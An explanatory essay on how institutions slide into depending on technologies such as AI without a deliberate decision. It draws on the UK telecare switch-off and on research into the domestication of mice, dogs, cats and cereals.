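# How institutions come to depend on AI without deciding to

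## Using a technology, depending on it, and deciding to depend on it

An institution depends on a technology when it can no longer do some part of its work properly without it. Some institutions choose this dependence, with a person in charge weighing what would happen if the technology failed and accepting the risk. Others drift into it. Staff adopt a tool because it saves them time, the older way of working falls out of use, and years later someone discovers that nobody remembers how to do the job by hand. Artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software that writes, classifies, predicts or acts in ways that used to take a person, can enter an institution through similarly small steps. Biologists study a comparable drift, called the commensal pathway, in animals that moved into human settlements for food and ended up unable to live anywhere else.

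Telecare's dependence on the British telephone network is a recent example of such drift, though it doesn't involve AI. An estimated 2 million people in the UK use telecare (pendants, wristbands and fall detectors that call for help), according to the UK government's *Telecare National Action Plan*. Pressing the button typically sets off an automatic call to carers or the emergency services over the landline, as the BBC's *Virgin Media fined £24m for leaving vulnerable customers 'at risk of harm'* explained. Councils hand these devices out, housing associations install them and families buy them. Most ran on the old copper network, and because the line was already in the house, people buying a pendant had little reason to consider whether a frail person's safety should depend on one kind of telephone line.

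Then the phone companies began to retire their copper lines. *On hold*, an academic working paper on the switchover, dates the announcement to 2017, with completion planned for 2025. Community Care's *Government unveils plan to prevent risks to telecare users from digital switchover* (2025) reported that the industry started the process independently of government. In a 2022 plan, the government warned that most telecare devices were analogue and would stop working, and that alarms on digital lines could fail in a power cut unless both the device and the router had batteries. In June and November 2023 two people died when their devices failed after the switchover, according to the consumer group Which?, and ministers told the companies to pause forced migrations. The communications regulator, Ofcom (2025), later fined Virgin Media £23.8 million for disconnecting telecare customers. The deadline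 has moved to 31 January 2027. Euronews' *One million UK customers at risk as end of analogue phone line looms* (2026) reported that about a million lines still had to be moved with three months to go.

Lift telephones, card terminals, CCTV and door-entry systems can rely on the same lines as alarms, according to 4ni's *Households And Businesses Urged To Prepare For Analogue Phone Switch-Off* (2026). A director at Openreach, the company that runs most of the network, said in it that people might not think of such equipment as part of their telephone service. Most people had no reason to think about the connection until their line was about to be switched off.

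### Reliance, dependence and the removal test

Reliance is regular use of a technology for a task that people could still do adequately without it. Dependence begins when they could not do the task adequately without it. The difference is whether there is an adequate fallback, meaning the people, skills, equipment and procedures that would do the work if the technology were gone. Reliance and dependence look the same on an ordinary day because the technology is running and the work is getting done. Telling them apart requires the removal test, which means observing whether the function continues when the technology is taken away by accident, by order or in a drill.

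Suppose two town councils each use an AI system to sort 1,000 letters a day, and each has promised residents that every letter will reach the right department by the next morning. Both switch the system off for a week. In Northtown, clerks who used to sort by hand do so again and, with some overtime, clear all 1,000 a day. Northtown relies on its system. In Southtown, the experienced clerks have retired and the newer ones never learned which department handles what, so the office clears only 300 a day. Southtown depends on its system, though its managers may have called it a convenience until the test. An institution's fallback ratio is the work it could do without the technology divided by the work it must do. Southtown's is 300/1,000, or 0.3, and Northtown's is at least 1. Southtown's newer clerks also illustrate deskilling, which covers both losing a skill because a machine does the work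 and never learning the skill at all.

The result depends on the standard of service required and the length of the test. If Southtown had promised next-day sorting only for urgent letters, say 250 a day, it would have passed. Northtown might fail a three-month test, once its clerks had tired of overtime. A drill is therefore good evidence only about outages of roughly the same length. Accidental removals, such as the telecare failures of 2023, test dependence under real conditions, but they cause harm that no one would knowingly accept. Institutions can monitor dependence less disruptively with an indicator, a regularly measured quantity that would reveal growing dependence before a failure does. Southtown could have tracked the number of clerks able to sort unaided.

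Exit cost is the time, money and output an institution would lose by giving up a technology or changing its supplier. If Southtown needed six months and £200,000 to hire and train sorters again, and letters went astray in the meantime, all of that would be its exit cost. If it could also move to a rival company's sorting system in an afternoon, it would depend heavily on AI sorting but hardly at all on the company that currently sells it.

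### What counts as a decision to depend

An institution decides to depend on a technology when someone with authority considers the loss of the alternative and accepts it. In Southtown, that person might have been a chief executive who saw that manual sorting would disappear with the last experienced clerk, thought through what an outage would then do, and still let manual sorting disappear. Such a decision can be sensible, because keeping a fallback for every function would be expensive, and most institutions should probably not try.

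People make many other decisions on the way to dependence, and in hindsight it is easy to mistake one of them for a decision to depend. A council that issues pendant alarms is deciding to use a tool, and it can choose a good one without considering the copper phone lines that carry the calls. A manufacturer that decides to supply the alarms is making a judgement about customers. It is responsible for whether the alarms work, but has no say in how a council organises care. Closing down the alternative is closer to a decision to depend, because it removes the fallback directly, and those who do it usually act deliberately and in public. Even they may be thinking about something else. The phone companies had good reason to retire a network that Ofcom describes as past its intended lifespan and increasingly unreliable. They were making a decision about their network, but it would also make pendant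 alarms, a service run by others, depend on routers and mains electricity.

Britain came closest to deciding to depend on the digital line with a charter between government and the major phone companies, followed by the telecare action plan of February 2025. Under both, Community Care reported, no telecare user should move to a digital line until someone has confirmed that a working alarm is in place. The companies also agreed to work towards batteries that would give more than an hour's access to emergency services in a power cut. People with authority considered what users stood to lose and set terms for accepting it, but they did so after the deaths, and the action plan came about eight years after the announcement. *On hold* describes confusion over which responsibilities belonged to national government, local government, telecare providers and phone companies, which may partly explain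 the delay. Someone with authority has to make the decision to depend, and for years it was unclear who that was. A checkpoint is meant to prevent this by setting a fixed occasion on which a named person or body must decide whether growing dependence is acceptable.

### Three routes to domestication

The archaeologist Melinda Zeder's *Pathways to Animal Domestication* (2012) separated three routes by which animals entered a domestic relationship with people, and Larson and Fuller's *The Evolution of Animal Domestication* (2014) worked out how each could operate. The Victorian scientist Francis Galton had instead thought that dogs began with wolf pups that hunters caught and reared. A deliberate origin like this seems natural because dogs such as sheepdogs are so useful.

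Dogs and cats became domesticated through the commensal pathway, in which people don't set out to domesticate anything. People camp, cook and throw away scraps, which attracts animals or their prey. Tamer animals, which let people come closer before they run, benefit most.

The prey pathway begins with hunters who wanted a steadier supply of meat. They began killing young males and sparing females, then managed whole herds, and eventually controlled what the animals ate and which of them bred. Sheep, goats and cattle were domesticated this way. Larson and Fuller suspect that this pathway was as accidental as the commensal one, and that each step was a response to a shrinking supply of game.

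Only the directed pathway starts with the aim of domesticating a species. People who already kept domestic animals could imagine a tame version of a wild species and set out to produce it, as they did with horses and donkeys for transport. This pathway is also shorter. *Why Were Zebras Not Domesticated?* (Steklis, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) counts two transitions on it before people control captive animals and their breeding, compared with three on the commensal and prey pathways.

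The commensal pathway runs through five steps:

1. **Attraction**, or anthropophily: animals come to the edges of human settlements for food.
2. **Habituation:** they grow used to people and flee less readily.
3. **Commensalism:** they live off the settlement, and people put up with them.
4. **Partnership:** people begin to get something in return.
5. **Controlled breeding:** people confine the animals and choose which of them mate.

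Deliberate selection therefore comes last and acts on a population that has already adapted. Many populations never reach that stage. Biologists call an animal that lives at least partly in human habitats a synanthrope, though Larson and Fuller note that the word is mostly reserved for pests.

In ecology, commensalism has a narrower meaning. Mathis and Bronstein, in *Our Current Understanding of Commensalism*, define it as an interaction in which one species gains while the other experiences no net effect, and they add that ecologists mention it often but study it surprisingly little. By this definition, only the middle of the commensal pathway is commensal, because people are also gaining by the time of partnership. It is also hard to establish that there is no net effect, since some harms may have gone unnoticed. But unnoticed harms hardly affect whether people tolerate a newcomer, because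 one that seems harmless gives them no reason to make a decision about it.

### Dependence as the criterion

Biologists have long disagreed about when an animal counts as domestic, and many of their definitions are based on human control. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, reject control and intention as criteria. They define domestication as the evolution of a nonhuman population in response to an anthropogenic niche, an environment that human activity creates. They count a population as domestic when it cannot sustain itself outside such a niche, meaning that any group living outside it is a sink population, in which the death rate exceeds the birth rate.

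They place populations on a spectrum, which they divide into five categories according to how much human disturbance a population tolerates or needs.

| Category | Where the population thrives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Obligate recluse | Where human disturbance is absent | Wolves in the far north of Canada |
| Human avoider | Where disturbance is rare | African wildcats on thinly populated ranches |
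| Human tolerant | Where disturbance is occasional | Coyotes that pass through populated areas at night |
| Human exploiter | Where disturbance is ongoing, though the population would persist without it | Red foxes |
| Obligate synanthrope (domestic) | Only where disturbance is ongoing | Bed bugs |

Foxes and bed bugs both do well around people, but if the human niche suddenly disappeared, foxes would survive and bed bugs very likely would not. This is the same removal test, applied to a population instead of a town council. It separates human exploiters such as foxes, which rely on people, from obligate synanthropes such as bed bugs, which depend on them.

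Dropping intention from the definition of domestication has some odd results. Horses no longer count as domestic, because free-living herds sustain themselves, while the brown rat does count, though hardly anyone wanted it. Lord and colleagues accept these results. They point out that between 76 and 83 per cent of all dogs live outside direct human control, so control poorly describes even the most familiar domestic animal. Present use is also a poor guide to how a relationship began. Rice farming attracted the ancestors of chickens more than 500 years before people regularly ate them.

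The definition also lets a population become domestic without changing. Western honey bees nest in large hollow trees and in buildings. If people destroyed the bees' native habitat and the bees could use no other natural site, they would become obligate synanthropes. Polecats on most farms benefit from the rich hunting but don't need it, while in the coldest parts of their range they cannot survive the winter without warm buildings. A species can also stop depending on people when its environment changes. Lord and colleagues found no house cats living independently of people in the species' original Eurasian habitats, but in Australia, where the cats' natural competitors are missing, some populations sustain themselves in remote desert.

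*Dogs. Bedbugs. Corn. They all have this one thing in common* (Brookshire, 2025) reports several other scientists' doubts. The ecologist Chris Schell regards domestication as something that humans direct, and the biologist Carlos Driscoll looks for genetic change. Eben Gering, an evolutionary biologist, objects that "obligate synanthrope" already names what Lord and colleagues describe, so calling it "domestic" only confuses the older literature. This objection is about the word and doesn't affect the criterion, since one can still ask whether a population could live without the human niche, even without knowing what anyone intended. The archaeobotanist Amy Bogaard raises the harder problem of where a human niche ends, given that climate change alters ecosystems far from any house or field. It is similarly hard to say where an institution's dependence on AI ends, because a firm that gives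 up AI may still have a bank, a supplier and an accountant that use it.

### Two ways to carry the comparison over to AI

One way to apply the domestication analogy is to treat AI as the newcomer and the institution as the settlement. The scraps correspond to chores such as taking minutes and writing first drafts, along with the data and subscription fees that come with them. Staff try AI tools on these chores and get used to them, managers tolerate the tools because they seem to cost nothing, and people eventually arrange the work so that both staff and AI have a part in it. Controlled breeding would correspond to an institution ordering models trained to its own specification. Lord and colleagues' criterion is then whether the AI could keep going outside a niche in which people supply the electricity and chips and pay for its services.

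The comparison can also be reversed, with people, or the institutions they staff, as the population that adapts. An institution's niche is then the surroundings and resources to which it has adapted, and AI maintains that niche by supplying instant drafts, cheap code and answers at any hour. The institution adapts by hiring, training, budgeting and setting procedures on the assumption that the AI will be there, rather than through genetic change. An institution that thrives on AI but could manage without it corresponds to the human exploiter, and one that could not corresponds to the obligate synanthrope.

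Applying it in this direction goes beyond what Lord and colleagues allow. They hold that domestication requires a nonhuman organism, and that humans, who define the anthropogenic niche, cannot be more or less adapted to it. Zeder cites other biologists who swap the roles, contending that domesticated animals and plants manipulated unwitting humans into the relationship, benefiting themselves at the expense of human fitness. The domesticator can also be nonhuman. *Domestication via the commensal pathway in a fish-invertebrate mutualism* (2020) applies the idea to a fish and an invertebrate, and argues that the prey and directed pathways require intentional behaviour from the domesticator. The commensal pathway has no such requirement, so a domesticator can follow it without planning to.

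An institution could fit both descriptions at once, but they call for different checks. An observer who treats AI as the newcomer would ask who let it in and what keeps it there, while one who treats people as the adapting population would check whether the clerks can still sort the letters.

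## Wolves, mice and cats that moved into human settlements

### House mice before farming

The house mouse is the simplest case of the commensal pathway, because people never wanted it. Researchers studying the origins of dogs or cats have to ask what people hoped to gain from them, but the archaeozoologist Lior Weissbrod said in Scientific American's *Of Mice and Men* that with mice, "we are looking purely at ecology".

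House mice moved in with people when the Natufians, hunter-gatherers of the Levant (the lands along the eastern Mediterranean), began living in one place for long periods. Researchers used to think the mice came later, when farmers began storing grain roughly 11,500 years ago. Cucchi, Papayianni and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking the Near Eastern origins and European dispersal*, identified 829 ancient mice from 43 sites by the shape of a molar, and checked the few best-preserved ones with DNA and radiocarbon dating. The oldest house mice they found in a settlement came from 'Ain Mallaha, a Natufian site in the Jordan Valley, in layers between 14,500 and 13,000 years old, about two thousand years before large-scale grain storage.

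A lasting settlement suited mice even without granaries. Buildings sheltered them from the weather and from predators, and they could eat food waste and small stores of wild barley, wheat and nuts. But house mice had to compete with the Macedonian mouse, which was native to the region. Cucchi and colleagues found house mice only at the largest and longest-occupied Natufian sites, such as 'Ain Mallaha. At smaller sites occupied for shorter periods, they found only the Macedonian mouse. They concluded that house mice could displace the native species only where many people lived close together for a long time. The house mouse's longer tail may have made it better at climbing and escaping indoors, which would have helped it little in camps that people often left.

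The people of 'Ain Mallaha sometimes moved away, which tested how much the house mice there depended on them. In *Origins of house mice in ecological niches created by settled hunter-gatherers* (2017), Weissbrod, Cucchi and others tracked the balance between house mice and Macedonian mice over time. House mice took over when people stayed for long stretches. Macedonian mice regained ground when drought or food shortages made people move more often, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Mouse in the house tells tale of human settlement*. House mice had lived without people for tens of thousands of years in what is now Iran, but in the Levant they couldn't compete with Macedonian mice unless people gave them an advantage. Whether an animal needs people can therefore depend on which competitors it has.

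Weissbrod also studied mice in the homes of Maasai herders in southern Kenya, who were beginning to settle for longer periods. Scientific American reported that a long-tailed species of spiny mouse was thriving there at the expense of a short-tailed relative, much as house mice had at 'Ain Mallaha. The Maasai stored little grain and had no strong feelings about the mice. Their neighbours, who farmed and stored grain, talked about how to get rid of the mice. If the Natufians were as indifferent as the Maasai, nobody had a reason to act against the mice until there were granaries to protect, and by then mice had been living in settlements for about two thousand years.

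Farming gave house mice a much more secure home. Cucchi and colleagues found them at every early farming site they sampled in the Levant, Anatolia and the Zagros mountains, and on Cyprus, which the mice reached as stowaways. Villages grew from less than two hectares to more than ten and kept large stores of grain. Cucchi and colleagues think these conditions made the western house mouse dependent on people. But house mice did not follow the first farmers into Greece, probably because the villages there were small and had no communal stores, and because native mice already lived around them. House mice reached the Aegean only about 4,000 years ago, with Bronze Age towns and shipping.

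### How wolves could become tamer without anyone breeding them

The scavenger account of the dog's origin uses similar reasoning. Wolves differ, partly by inheritance, in how close they let a person come before they run. Suppose hunters leave bones and offal around their camps. A wolf that waits a moment before running eats more of this food than one that bolts at the first human voice, so it is more likely to survive a hard winter and raise pups, some of which inherit its tolerance. The next generation of wolves around the camps is slightly bolder on average, and again the boldest do best, though nobody is choosing which wolves breed. Many generations later, people might notice that the wolves around their camp warn them of strangers, and begin to favour the most useful ones.

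This process differs from habituation, in which an individual wolf loses its fear after many harmless encounters with people. A wolf can't pass on that loss of fear through its genes. Habituation may bring wolves closer to a camp, but the population changes only if the wolves that do well there have an inherited tendency to tolerate people.

A wolf that changed only by becoming more tolerant would be bold, but still far from a dog. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev and his colleagues bred silver foxes, choosing the parents for tameness. *Rapid evolution of prehistoric dogs from wolves by natural and sexual selection* (Elzinga, Kulwicki and colleagues, 2025) cites this work as evidence that selecting for tameness can also produce seemingly unrelated traits, such as floppy ears and shorter snouts. Biologists call this cluster of traits domestication syndrome. One proposed explanation involves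 the neural crest, a group of cells in the embryo that contributes to many parts of the body, but other researchers dispute it.

Belyaev's fox experiment makes the scavenger account more plausible because it suggests that selection for tolerance of people could by itself have produced much of what distinguishes dogs from wolves. But his team started with farmed foxes and deliberately chose which ones would breed. The experiment is evidence of what selection for tameness does, but it didn't test whether leftovers around a camp could have exerted the same pressure on wild wolves.

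### The case for adopted pups

Serpell (2021), in *Commensalism or Cross-Species Adoption?*, argues that wolves could not have lived by scavenging from ice age people. His first objection is that there was too little food. By one estimate, fewer than 30,000 people lived in all of Europe during the coldest part of the last ice age. Estimates for Africa, Eurasia and Australasia combined range from 2 to 12 people per 100 square kilometres. A wolf needs up to about 3 kilograms of high-protein food a day to breed successfully. Serpell doubts that people left enough to support a lasting population of scavengers, even if they gathered in some places more than others. Recent hunter-gatherers have also been careful with animal remains. The Koyukon of Alaska, for example, believed that wasting an animal brought bad luck, and they stored meat where scavengers could not spoil it.

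Serpell also doubts that people would have tolerated bold wolves near their children. A habituated wolf is dangerous because it has lost its fear of people but has no social bond with them. In Algonquin Park in Canada, four wolves attacked people on five occasions between 1987 and 2000, after weeks or months of visiting campsites where campers fed them. In Brookshire (2025), *Maybe dogs didn't need us at all to domesticate themselves*, the palaeontologist Mietje Germonpré similarly objects that archaeological evidence suggests people of the period kept large carnivores away from their camps to protect stored food and refuse.

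Serpell prefers a version of Galton's idea that people raised wolf pups. Many recent hunter-gatherers have kept young wild animals as pets, and some women breast-fed pups that were too young for solid food. Wolf pups form their main social bonds between about one and three weeks of age. A pup handled during those weeks could grow up treating people as family, and would have been safer to live with than a scavenger that had only stopped running away from them. Most adopted wolves would have wandered off as adults, but a few of the friendliest might have stayed and bred, particularly where hunters had meat to spare. Hunters living on lean game in an ice-age winter could have fed surplus meat to wolves, because people can get only about a fifth of their energy from protein.

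This account has weaknesses too. Serpell acknowledges that it relies on evidence from recent hunter-gatherers, who may not have behaved like ice age people. *The human-initiated model of wolf domestication* notes that it also doesn't explain how hand-reared wolves stopped breeding with wild ones. Some researchers suggest that people tethered female wolves until they had a litter, then killed the mothers and raised the pups. Others think that people kept only the adults that could live with them peacefully. Neither idea has much direct evidence.

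The two sides disagree about whether wolves made the first approach, by scavenging, or people did, by adopting pups. Even if people did, they needn't have planned to create dogs, since someone who carried a pup home was only deciding to keep that pup. Serpell himself thinks wolf domestication was probably unintentional at first, because nobody had yet seen a domestic animal, so nobody could have foreseen the benefits.

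### Two conditions for self-domestication

Critics of the scavenger account have also argued that natural selection would have been too slow. Elzinga and colleagues tested this objection with a computer simulation covering 15,000 years. Each simulated wolf has a tolerance score, *t*, between 0 for a typical wolf and 1 for an animal that behaves like a dog around people. The simulation starts with 500 wolves, most of them with low scores, and repeats the same steps every year:

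1. **Human food:** wolves compete for leftovers. More tolerant wolves tend to get earlier turns, and a wolf that gets a turn succeeds with probability *t*.
2. **Wild food:** wolves that are still hungry compete for prey. Here the less tolerant have the advantage, and the probability of success is 1 − *t*.
3. **Deaths:** wolves that found neither kind of food starve, and some of the others die of other causes.
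4. **Breeding:** the survivors mate. A pup's score usually falls between those of its parents, with a little random variation, but one pup in a hundred gets a completely random score.

The first two steps put wolves with middling scores at a disadvantage. A wolf that gets a turn at both kinds of food will eat with probability *t* + (1 − *t*)². This is 0.91 for a wolf with a score of 0.1 or 0.9, but only 0.75 for one with a score of 0.5. Selection therefore tends to split the population into specialists on wild food and on human food. Breeding works against the split, because most pups of a wolf scoring 0.1 and a wolf scoring 0.9 will score in between.

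So the outcome depended on how the wolves chose mates. Elzinga and colleagues counted a split only if the population had two distinct groups for at least 1,500 years in a row. When females preferred males with scores similar to their own, 74.2 per cent of runs produced a split, typically after about 8,000 years. No runs produced a split when females mated at random. It is plausible that similar wolves would mate with each other. The evolutionary biologist Bridgett vonHoldt told Brookshire that tamer wolves would probably do so simply because they lived near each other.

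The other condition is a steady supply of human food. In the standard runs, leftovers made up an average of 15 per cent of all the wolves' food over the 15,000 years. That is a generous assumption if Serpell is right about how few people there were and how little they threw away. When Elzinga and colleagues tried a much wider range of values for the amount of human food and other uncertain quantities, only 6.7 per cent of runs produced a split, even when wolves chose similar mates. The amount of human food was among the quantities that most affected the result. The simulation weakens the objection about time, but Elzinga and colleagues accept that the objection about food may have substantial merit.

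### What the oldest dog genomes settle

Two papers published in *Nature* in March 2026 moved the earliest firm evidence for dogs back by almost 5,000 years. Until then, the oldest dog that geneticists had confirmed with DNA from the cell nucleus was one that lived about 10,900 years ago. *Dogs were widely distributed across western Eurasia during the Palaeolithic* (Marsh, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) reports DNA from two older dogs, one that lived about 15,800 years ago at Pınarbaşı in Türkiye and another that lived about 14,300 years ago at Gough's Cave in England. *Genomic history of early dogs in Europe* (Bergström, Furtwängler and colleagues, 2026) identifies a third, from Kesslerloch in Switzerland, that lived about 14,200 years ago. Several animals from around 30,000 years ago had skulls like those of early dogs, but their genomes showed that they were wolves.

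These results establish that dogs lived with hunter-gatherers long before anyone farmed. They are also evidence against one version of the scavenger account, which placed domestication between 15,000 and 8,000 years ago, when people in Europe were forming larger, more permanent settlements and leaving bigger rubbish heaps. At least some dogs already existed by then and had largely stopped interbreeding with wolves.

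People were also treating dogs as more than scavengers. At Pınarbaşı they buried puppies in the same area as their own dead, and the chemistry of the puppies' bones suggests their mothers ate fish, probably from people's catches. At Gough's Cave, people modified the bones of dead dogs and humans in similar ways. The dogs from these two sites were more like each other than like any other dogs in the study, although the people they lived with belonged to different populations. Marsh and colleagues infer that hunter-gatherer groups passed dogs on to one another. The geneticist Laurent Frantz, one of the study's leaders, argued in LMU Munich's *Oldest dog DNA in world discovered* (2026) that dogs must therefore have been important to people, perhaps as an alarm system, although their role remains unclear.

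None of this shows what people intended at the start. Bergström and colleagues think that domestication probably happened several thousand years before the Kesslerloch dog lived, but they cannot tell where it happened or how many times. A dog that people fed, traded and buried was already a partner. Its ancestors could have come to camps for bones, or people could have brought them there as pups, and the dog's genome and grave might look the same either way.

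### Wildcats in the Levant and leopard cats in China

The standard story of how cats were domesticated long seemed secure because it fit the commensal pathway so well. In this account, grain attracted mice, mice attracted wildcats, and farmers in the Levant tolerated the wildcats because they killed the mice. Cucchi and colleagues suggest that wildcats may have begun hunting around Natufian settlements as early as 14,500 years ago, though archaeologists have found few wildcat bones there. About 11,000 years ago, settlers took wildcats to Cyprus, which had no native ones. About 9,500 years ago, someone on the island buried a cat close to a person. The genetics of living cats also seemed to support the story. *Genetics of randomly bred cats support the cradle of cat domestication* (2022) compared more than 1,000 cats and placed their origin in the eastern Mediterranean.

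Ancient DNA has since cast doubt on the Levantine part of this story. According to The Business Standard's *Ancient DNA reshapes the origin story of house cats*, a 2025 study in *Science* analysed 87 ancient and modern cat genomes and concluded that domestic cats came from North Africa. They spread into Europe only about 2,000 years ago, probably as the Roman Empire expanded. If so, the wildcats that hunted in the Levant's first villages did not give rise to today's house cats, despite living around people for thousands of years. Ancient DNA is probably better evidence of where cats originated than the DNA of living cats, which may be misleading because people have moved cats around for so long. North African wildcats may still have followed their own commensal pathway.

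China offers a clearer case of a cat that lived with people and never became domestic: the leopard cat, a small, spotted wild species native to Asia. *The late arrival of domestic cats in China via the Silk Road* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2025) analysed 22 cat bones from 14 archaeological sites and found that leopard cats lived around people from at least 5,400 years ago until about AD 150. Peking University reported that all the cat remains from near human sites before about AD 220 belonged to leopard cats. Archaeologists had earlier mistaken some of them for domestic cats, since a cat's presence in a farming village looked like evidence that people had domesticated it. *Earliest "Domestic" Cats in China Identified as Leopard Cat* (Vigne, Evin and colleagues, 2016) corrected the mistake by examining the shape of the bones.

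Leopard cats hunted the plentiful rodents in farming settlements, and farmers probably tolerated the cats for that reason. People also depicted them in paintings and on decorative plates, according to Archaeology's *Cat Trails* (2026). Leopard cats had arguably reached the partnership stage of the commensal pathway, since people benefited too.

The Han dynasty fell in AD 220. About 400 years of cold, dry weather, poor harvests, unrest and falling population followed, according to NDTV. Leopard cats disappeared from the settlements and probably withdrew to their natural habitats. The species survived this centuries-long removal from settlements, so it was what Lord and colleagues call a human exploiter, meaning that it thrived around people but could persist without them.

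Leopard cats didn't return when conditions improved. The earliest known domestic cat in China lived in about AD 730, having arrived along the Silk Road, and house cats filled much the same role as leopard cats had. The researchers, quoted by ScienceAlert, suggest that competition from house cats may have kept leopard cats out. Poultry farming had also spread, and leopard cats eat chickens. Twenty-two bones are a small sample for reconstructing several thousand years, so these explanations are tentative. But the sample does suggest that a wild animal can live with people for millennia, and be useful to them, without coming to depend on them.

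### Why some animals came to need people

Leopard cats protected grain and stayed wild, while western house mice ate grain and became dependent on people, so an animal's usefulness doesn't explain whether it became dependent. Time alone doesn't explain it either. Leopard cats lived around Chinese farms for some 3,500 years, longer than the 2,500 or so years between the first Natufian settlements and the early farming villages where, in Cucchi and colleagues' view, house mice came to depend on people.

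One likely difference is whether the animals living near people bred separately from the rest of their species. Dogs had largely stopped breeding with wolves by the time of the oldest genomes, and in Elzinga and colleagues' simulation no lasting split occurred unless similar wolves mated with each other. Australian dingoes lacked that separation. Serpell describes how Aboriginal people regularly took dingo pups from the wild and kept them as cherished pets, though the pups usually went back to the wild as adults. People had little reason to keep feeding a large animal that stole their food when they could fetch another pup. Because each new set of pets came from wild parents, adaptations to life with people had little chance to build up. The same may have been true of leopard cats if those in the villages kept mating with those in the surrounding country, but 22 bones aren't enough evidence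 to tell.

Whether the animals could survive elsewhere also mattered. Leopard cats had habitats to return to, while house mice in the Levant had to compete with Macedonian mice, which did better wherever people moved around. Among house mice, Cucchi and colleagues note that the eastern subspecies, which spread into Europe about 6,500 years ago, is better able to live away from people than the western one. Both live in people's houses, so finding a mouse indoors doesn't show how well its population would survive outside.

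Animals had more chance to become dependent on people where the niche people created lasted. The Natufians' moves repeatedly let wild mice return to 'Ain Mallaha, whereas later farming villages gave house mice food and shelter all year. Leopard cats could still live without people when the collapse after the Han dynasty interrupted their association with them.

People deliberately raised pups, buried dogs and shipped cats across the sea, but these choices are a poor guide to which animals became domestic. The settlers who took wildcats to Cyprus wanted them there, but those cats were probably not the ancestors of domestic cats. Mice established themselves on the same island although nobody wanted them.

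## Cereal farming and the people who came to need it

Like house mice, people came to depend on farming villages. Foragers who gathered wild barley could eat something else when it failed. Thousands of years later, many people in southwest Asia lived on cereals that they had to sow and that could no longer spread their own seed. The people had changed mostly in their numbers and habits rather than their genes, but they and the cereals could no longer easily do without each other. Archaeologists still disagree about how much of this anyone intended.

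### Rindos's three stages

The archaeologist David Rindos argued in *The Origins of Agriculture* (1984) that nobody needed to intend any of it. He was attacking what he called the "paradigm of consciousness", the assumption that farming began when people deliberately changed how they lived. Yee (1994), reviewing the book, explained that Rindos's model also did without population pressure, the other usual explanation. Rindos treated domestication as coevolution, in which two species change in response to each other, and distinguished three stages:

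1. **Incidental domestication:** people gather wild plants and scatter some of the seeds as they travel and eat. Plants that benefit from this become more common, but people still live on many wild foods.
2. **Specialized domestication:** people burn, clear and fertilise the ground around their homes. Some plants thrive there and come to need people to spread their seeds, while people eat more of these plants because they grow nearby.
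3. **Agricultural domestication:** people till, sow, weed and store. The crops live mainly in fields, and the people live mainly on the crops.

A feedback loop drives the change from one stage to the next. As Jones, Kluyver and colleagues describe it in a paper also called *The Origins of Agriculture*, plants that respond well to people become more plentiful, so people spend more time on them and less on gathering other food. That gives the same plants a further advantage. Rindos accepted that people acted with a purpose, for example by burning woodland to drive game or sowing seeds to bring a plant closer to home. But the plants would respond to these actions in the same way whatever the purpose.

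Many archaeologists of the time saw farming as a great human invention, and Spengler, Tang and colleagues write in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* that Rindos "was essentially run out of academia". Opinion has moved back towards his view since about 2010, though they find no consensus on how long domestication took or whether people played a conscious part in it.

### How long cereals took to change

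The ears of wild wheat and barley shatter when they ripen and drop their grain, while domestic ears hold theirs until someone threshes them. In the wild, a plant that keeps its grain leaves few offspring. It gains the advantage once people harvest ripe ears and sow some of the grain, because much of the shattering plants' grain has already fallen. Archaeobotanists can trace this change in ancient plant remains because ears that shatter naturally have smooth scars where they break, while threshed ears have rough ones.

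People were harvesting wild cereals long before non-shattering ears became common. *Wild cereal harvesting ca. 14,000 years ago at Jeftelik (Western Syria)* (Abdo, Palomo Pérez and colleagues, 2026) examines Natufian sickle blades. *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication* (Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues, 2026) reports large grains, which many archaeobotanists take as a sign of cultivation, at numerous sites between 9700 and 8700 BC. Non-shattering ears became dominant only between 7500 and 6300 BC. On these dates, cultivation came 1,200 to 3,400 years before fully domesticated cereals.

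Rye probably changed faster. It grew as a weed among other crops, so it followed a plant version of the commensal pathway. *Commensal domestication pathways amongst plants* estimates from the size of European grains that rye was domesticated in 500 to 1,000 years, and that its grain size increased at least twice as fast as that of wheat and barley.

### Larger grains without selection for yield

Lord and colleagues state that large grains came from competition between seedlings rather than from farmers choosing them. In a crowded plot with fertile soil, a large seed produces a large seedling, which can shade its neighbours and capture more light. The resulting plant then contributes more of the harvest, including the seed that people sow the following year. Grain size can therefore increase even if farmers pay no attention to it.

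The experiments that Jones and colleagues review support this explanation but do not prove it. One compared the wild ancestors of three cereals with 18 other wild grasses from the same region. The ancestors had larger seeds on average but did not yield more grain per plant, and a later experiment found that they did not yield more per unit of land either. Foragers who wanted the highest yield therefore had no obvious reason to pick those species. The ancestors did germinate faster and have larger seedlings. Seeds also became larger in vegetables that people grow for their leaves, stems or roots, where larger seeds do not provide more food.

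Farmers may still have selected for yield later. Domesticated cereals are larger than their wild ancestors, with larger seeds and higher yields. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell which of these traits selection acted on first.

Water also mattered. Whitlam and colleagues measured barley grains from el-Hemmeh in southern Jordan, where people lived before 8700 BC and again after 7500 BC. Grains from the first settlement, when the ears still shattered, were almost as large as those from the second, when most ears no longer did. Larger grains tended to come from plants that had received more water, though this accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in size. At nearby Sharara the barley had more water and smaller grains, so water can't explain the difference between the two sites.

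### The case that farmers chose knowingly

*When half is more than the whole* (Peleg, Abbo and Gopher, 2022) challenges the slow timetable. Emmer, an early wheat, has two versions of a gene that makes its ears shatter. If a mutation disables only one, the top half of the ear shatters and the bottom half holds its grain. A single ear can therefore leave both smooth and rough scars, and the proportions that archaeobotanists find may depend on the weather or the harvest date. A growing share of rough scars would then be poor evidence that the population was slowly evolving.

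Half-shattering ears also make a deliberate choice more plausible. In 20 years of surveys in Israel, Peleg and colleagues never found a wild emmer plant that kept all its grain, but they found stands of half-shattering ones. Foragers could have noticed these and taken their seed. Peleg and colleagues present the case that knowledgeable people domesticated crops quickly, in one region. They cite earlier research that concluded people could have domesticated einkorn, another early wheat, within 20 to 200 years.

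Their objection is strongest for emmer. In barley, disabling either of two genes stops the ear from shattering, although some crosses produce intermediate forms. The evidence from El-Hemmeh can't establish how quickly barley changed, because the site's two settlements were more than a thousand years apart. The argument for slow change depends on the sequence across many sites.

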